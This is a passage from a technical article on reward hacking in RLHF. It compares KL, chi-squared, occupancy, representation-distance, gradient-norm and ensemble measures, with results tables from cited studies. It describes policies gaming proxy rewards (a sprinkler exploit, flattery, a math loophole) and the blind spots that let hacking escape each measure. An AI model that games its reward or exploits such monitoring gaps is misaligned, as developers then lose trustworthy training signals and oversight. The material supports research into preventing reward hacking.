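Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy gains two standard deviations of proxy reward. If χ² is 6.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. For best-of-n with normally distributed scores and the same r, the formula guarantees an improvement only up to n = 21, or a KL divergence of about 2 nats. The formula describes the worst case, as do the limits on mean error.

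The log ratios used to estimate KL can also be used to estimate χ², but this can take far more responses. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average density ratio over the policy's own responses, and a few extreme responses dominate that average. Amini and colleagues measured a KL of 6.76 nats for a film-review policy. If its log ratios are normally distributed, their standard deviation must be √(2 × 6.76), or about 3.7, which is close to what the measurements imply. The average density ratio would then be about 740,000, although a typical response would have a ratio of only 860. The 1 in 8,500 responses with the highest ratios would account for half of the average, and a sample of 1,000 responses would usually contain none of them. A standard error of 10% would require about 30 responses for KL and 74 million for the average density ratio. Exact token-level calculations help less than they do for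 KL, because χ² does not split into a sum over tokens.

A χ² penalty does not require such a precise estimate. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, policies scored 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². This is weak evidence for χ², because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the policies at equal KL.

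### Where a policy ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a second change, which made more difference. A KL penalty usually compares action distributions, which describe what each policy would do in a given situation. They instead compared occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy actually reaches different situations, usually together with the actions it takes there.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time had nearly the same action distribution as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Small changes can add up like this when they push in the same direction. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it cannot leave, and the new policy has a 2% chance.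 The KL at each step is only 0.004 nats, but after 100 steps the chance of being in the bad state is 87% instead of 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost every penalty on action distributions fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded average speed, and cars trained without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. In the gridworld, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered.

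| Environment | Reference policy | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

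Replacing KL with χ² made little difference when the penalty compared action distributions. Comparing occupancy instead improved the result in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ, and χ² did better than KL when used this way. A version that compared only the situations reached was less consistent. It gave the best result of any penalty in the pandemic simulation, but its χ² form barely improved on the reference policy in the traffic simulation.

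Occupancy is harder to measure, because nobody can directly compute the probability of reaching a situation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and kept retraining it as the learned policy changed. The retraining may be why their penalty worked and the fixed classifier in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments did not.

For a language model that writes a single response, measuring occupancy adds nothing. The state before each token is the prompt and the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. A policy can therefore reach unusual text only by choosing unusual tokens, which the token KLs already count. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy and token KLs are equal when the token terms are added up. The two χ² divergences are also equal when the whole response is treated as a single action. They expect the two kinds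 of measure to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. For example, many different sequences of commands can leave a computer in the same state, and a measure based on occupancy could treat them alike.

### Distance inside the reward model

KL counts every change in wording, including changes that don't affect the reward model's score. Measuring distance in the reward model's internal representation, the numbers from which it calculates the score, could leave those changes out. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with a modified reward model called InfoRM, which passes each response through an information bottleneck, a compact set of noisy numbers. Training penalizes any information in these numbers that does not help predict which response people prefer.

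To measure distance, they compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the representations of the reference policy's responses. A new response with representation s is then at a Mahalanobis distance of

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Mahalanobis distance uses standard deviations as its unit and accounts for correlations between dimensions. If the reference responses have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another, moving one unit gives a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

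If the reference representations are roughly normally distributed, their squared distances follow the chi-squared distribution, which is different from the chi-squared divergence. Miao and colleagues flag a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of reference responses would be as far out. They measure the severity of reward hacking by the share of a policy's responses that are outliers, which should be about 1% for an unchanged policy.

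Tests of the method covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labeled responses as reward hacking if they were, for instance, excessively cautious, off target or repetitive. These responses were much further from the reference responses than the optimized policy's other responses. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. An average KL can't distinguish bad responses from good ones within a single policy. A stricter test would compare the distances with the same responses' log ratios, which also single out unusual text.

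The method depends on InfoRM's bottleneck, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. Even in InfoRM, simpler distances did not separate the responses well. The method also cannot distinguish two responses that InfoRM represents identically, even if one is true and the other false.

These experiments still measure distance from the reference policy, which was trained on ShareGPT conversations, while the reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons. But the formula needs only example responses, not their probabilities, so developers could calculate μ and Σ from the reward model's own training data. They would then not need to use the reference policy as a stand-in for D.

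Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward during training and compared this with a KL penalty, using InfoRM as the reward model in both cases. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's responses. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness prompts: distance penalty / KL penalty | Harmlessness prompts: distance penalty / KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
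| Llama 2 7B | 57% / 13% | 30% / 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% / 16% | 33% / 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% / 17% | 32% / 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% / 17% | 32% / 26% |

The distance penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is largest on the helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM showed no obvious reward hacking even without a penalty. There, the distance penalty was only slightly better than no penalty (28% to 24% for Llama 2), so the KL penalty probably did worse because it prevented useful changes, not because it failed to prevent errors that the distance penalty prevented. The comparison did not match the policies on KL.

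### Flat and sharp optima

Another measure is the gradient norm, which is how steeply the average proxy reward changes with the policy's weights. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks, where a slight change in the policy would lose much of the proxy reward.

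Their argument starts from the assumption that similar responses have similar true rewards. If two similar responses get very different proxy rewards, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose that the true rewards of two responses within a distance δ differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy are this close but differ by more than K in proxy reward. The reward model's loss on comparisons of the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

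2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. Guessing at random gives a total loss of 0.69. They also show that flat optima limit P, but this part of the proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not describe text. The first assumption can fail too, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

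The experiments provide more direct evidence that the gradient norm tracks reward model error. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. During training, they sampled pairs of its summaries, had a gold reward model choose the better one, and calculated the proxy reward model's loss on these choices. This loss measures how accurate the proxy is on the policy's current summaries. At regular intervals, they reset the reference policy in the KL penalty to the current policy. The gradient norm jumped after each reset, and the proxy's loss fell as the norm later fell. The published curves come from one training run, so they show that the two move together over time, but not whether the gradient norm can rank different policies.

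In a separate experiment, strong gradient regularization, a penalty on the gradient norm, reduced the proxy's loss below its value at the start of training. KL starts at zero and is positive once the policy changes, so the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses even though KL had increased. The loss also depends on how hard the pairs are to tell apart, which may explain part of the improvement. Neither a KL penalty nor resets produced such a drop.

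Their comparison of resets with an ordinary KL penalty comes closest to a test at matched KL. In their plot of gold reward against KL from the initial model, the runs with resets did better than those with any fixed penalty weight they tried. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold reward model scored higher than the dataset's own.

| Language model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
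| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. If each stage finds the exact optimum, the policy after k stages is proportional to π₁ · exp(k·r/β), where π₁ is the initial policy. A single stage with a penalty weight of β/k gives the same policy. Five stages at β = 0.3 should therefore match one long stage at β = 0.06. In the experiment, the proxy rewards were similar at the corresponding point, but the gold reward was much higher with resets, so the reward model error was smaller. Gradually weakening the penalty helped, but less than resets.

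Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to training settling into flatter regions before each reset. This could also explain why moving the reference improved results in the 2025 experiments on off-policy correction, even with the original reward model. But they did not separate the effect of flatness from a reset's other effects.

They also compared gradient regularization with a KL penalty, tuning the strength of each. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter policy's response beat the dataset's in 59.2% of cases with gradient regularization and 52.8% with KL. For two smaller models, gradient regularization's advantage was 1.6 points. The gap was wider on school mathematics problems when a small language model judged the answers. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached a true accuracy of 41.0% with gradient regularization, 24.2% with KL and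 20.7% with neither, though the team did not tune either penalty for this task. None of these comparisons was made at matched KL.

Estimating the gradient norm requires rewards and a backward pass through the policy, but no new labels. The added time can be small. In one setup, gradient regularization lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The gradient norm is harder to interpret than KL because its size depends on how the model is parameterized. It also becomes small whenever training converges, whether the policy is good or bad.

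Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could have flat optima that are wrong, and a later result suggests that this can happen. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole. Without gradient regularization, the true reward was 0.19 after one pass through the data and zero after two. Gradient regularization delayed the exploit, but the true reward still fell from a peak of 0.51 to 0.39 after one pass and to zero after two. A loophole that works on every problem may well be a broad, flat optimum. All the runs also had a weak KL penalty of 0.001, which did not prevent the collapse.

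Deng and colleagues propose measuring the direction of the weight changes instead. They compared the main direction of change at steps 20 and 80. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.6 in one where the model exploited the loophole. Restricting training to directions learned from a few steps on clean data kept true reward above 0.5 after two passes. The study is preliminary and covers a single task, and the restriction requires clean data, which developers may not have.

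### Disagreement among reward models

If reward models trained on the same comparisons rank two new responses differently, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement can therefore reveal some errors without new labels.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. They tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If the five scores are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the mean is 3 and the lowest is 2. The variance is 4, so with a variance weight of 0.5 the third method gives 1.

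The experiment compared single reward models with ensembles that combined their members' scores by using the mean, the lowest score, or a variance penalty. It used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, and a larger reward model for the gold scores. The standard formula gives every method the same nominal KL at the same n, so KL could not have distinguished these policies. At the highest n, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the advantage rose to about 75%. With the wrong labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, while the lowest score and the variance penalty did not. However, the experiment tests the combined scores as targets for selection and does not show how closely disagreement between reward models tracks the size of the error.

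In PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, only a weight of 0.2 stopped overoptimization, and it lowered the final gold score considerably.

Ensembles cannot detect an error that all their members share. Suppose five reward models each overrate a flattering response by two points, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their scores almost agree, so the variance is tiny, but the average is still about two points too high. Adding more models reduces only the random error in the average.

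Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that optimizing against one reward model often failed to improve the score from another trained on the same data, so disagreement between reward models did contain useful information. But some forms of reward hacking survived the use of ensembles because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average converges to the best policy for the members' shared mean reward. If that mean is biased, adding more reward models doesn't remove the bias from the policy.

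More recent comparisons suggest that improving one reward model can help more than averaging several. Miao and colleagues trained some policies with InfoRM, a single reward model, and others with the mean of an ensemble. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy in 35% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the language model, and the ensemble policy in 15% to 22%.

### What KL still has in its favour

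The table lists what each measure requires beyond sampled responses, and whether anyone in these studies compared it with KL at matched KL.

| Measure | What it requires | Comparison at matched KL |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Log-probabilities from both policies | Not applicable |
| Chi-squared | The same log-probabilities, but far more samples | No |
| Occupancy | A classifier that keeps training on both policies' behaviour | No |
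| Distance in the reward model | A bottleneck reward model and access to its internals | No |
| Gradient norm | Rewards and gradients through the policy | Only indirectly, through resets |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models | Yes, as a selection rule in best-of-n |

An outside researcher with the weights of both policies can measure KL without labels or access to the reward model. KL also has a fixed zero point and a unit that does not depend on how a model represents its weights. Within a single training run, values measured with the same prompts and reference policy are directly comparable, so KL is useful for deciding when to stop training or which checkpoints to examine.

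KL's independence from the reward model can also be an advantage. If the reward models in an ensemble all give a flattering response the same inflated score, there is no disagreement to signal the error. InfoRM also misses the error if it represents the response like an ordinary one, because the response is then not an outlier. But if the reference policy rarely flatters, KL rises as flattery becomes more common, regardless of how the reward models score it.
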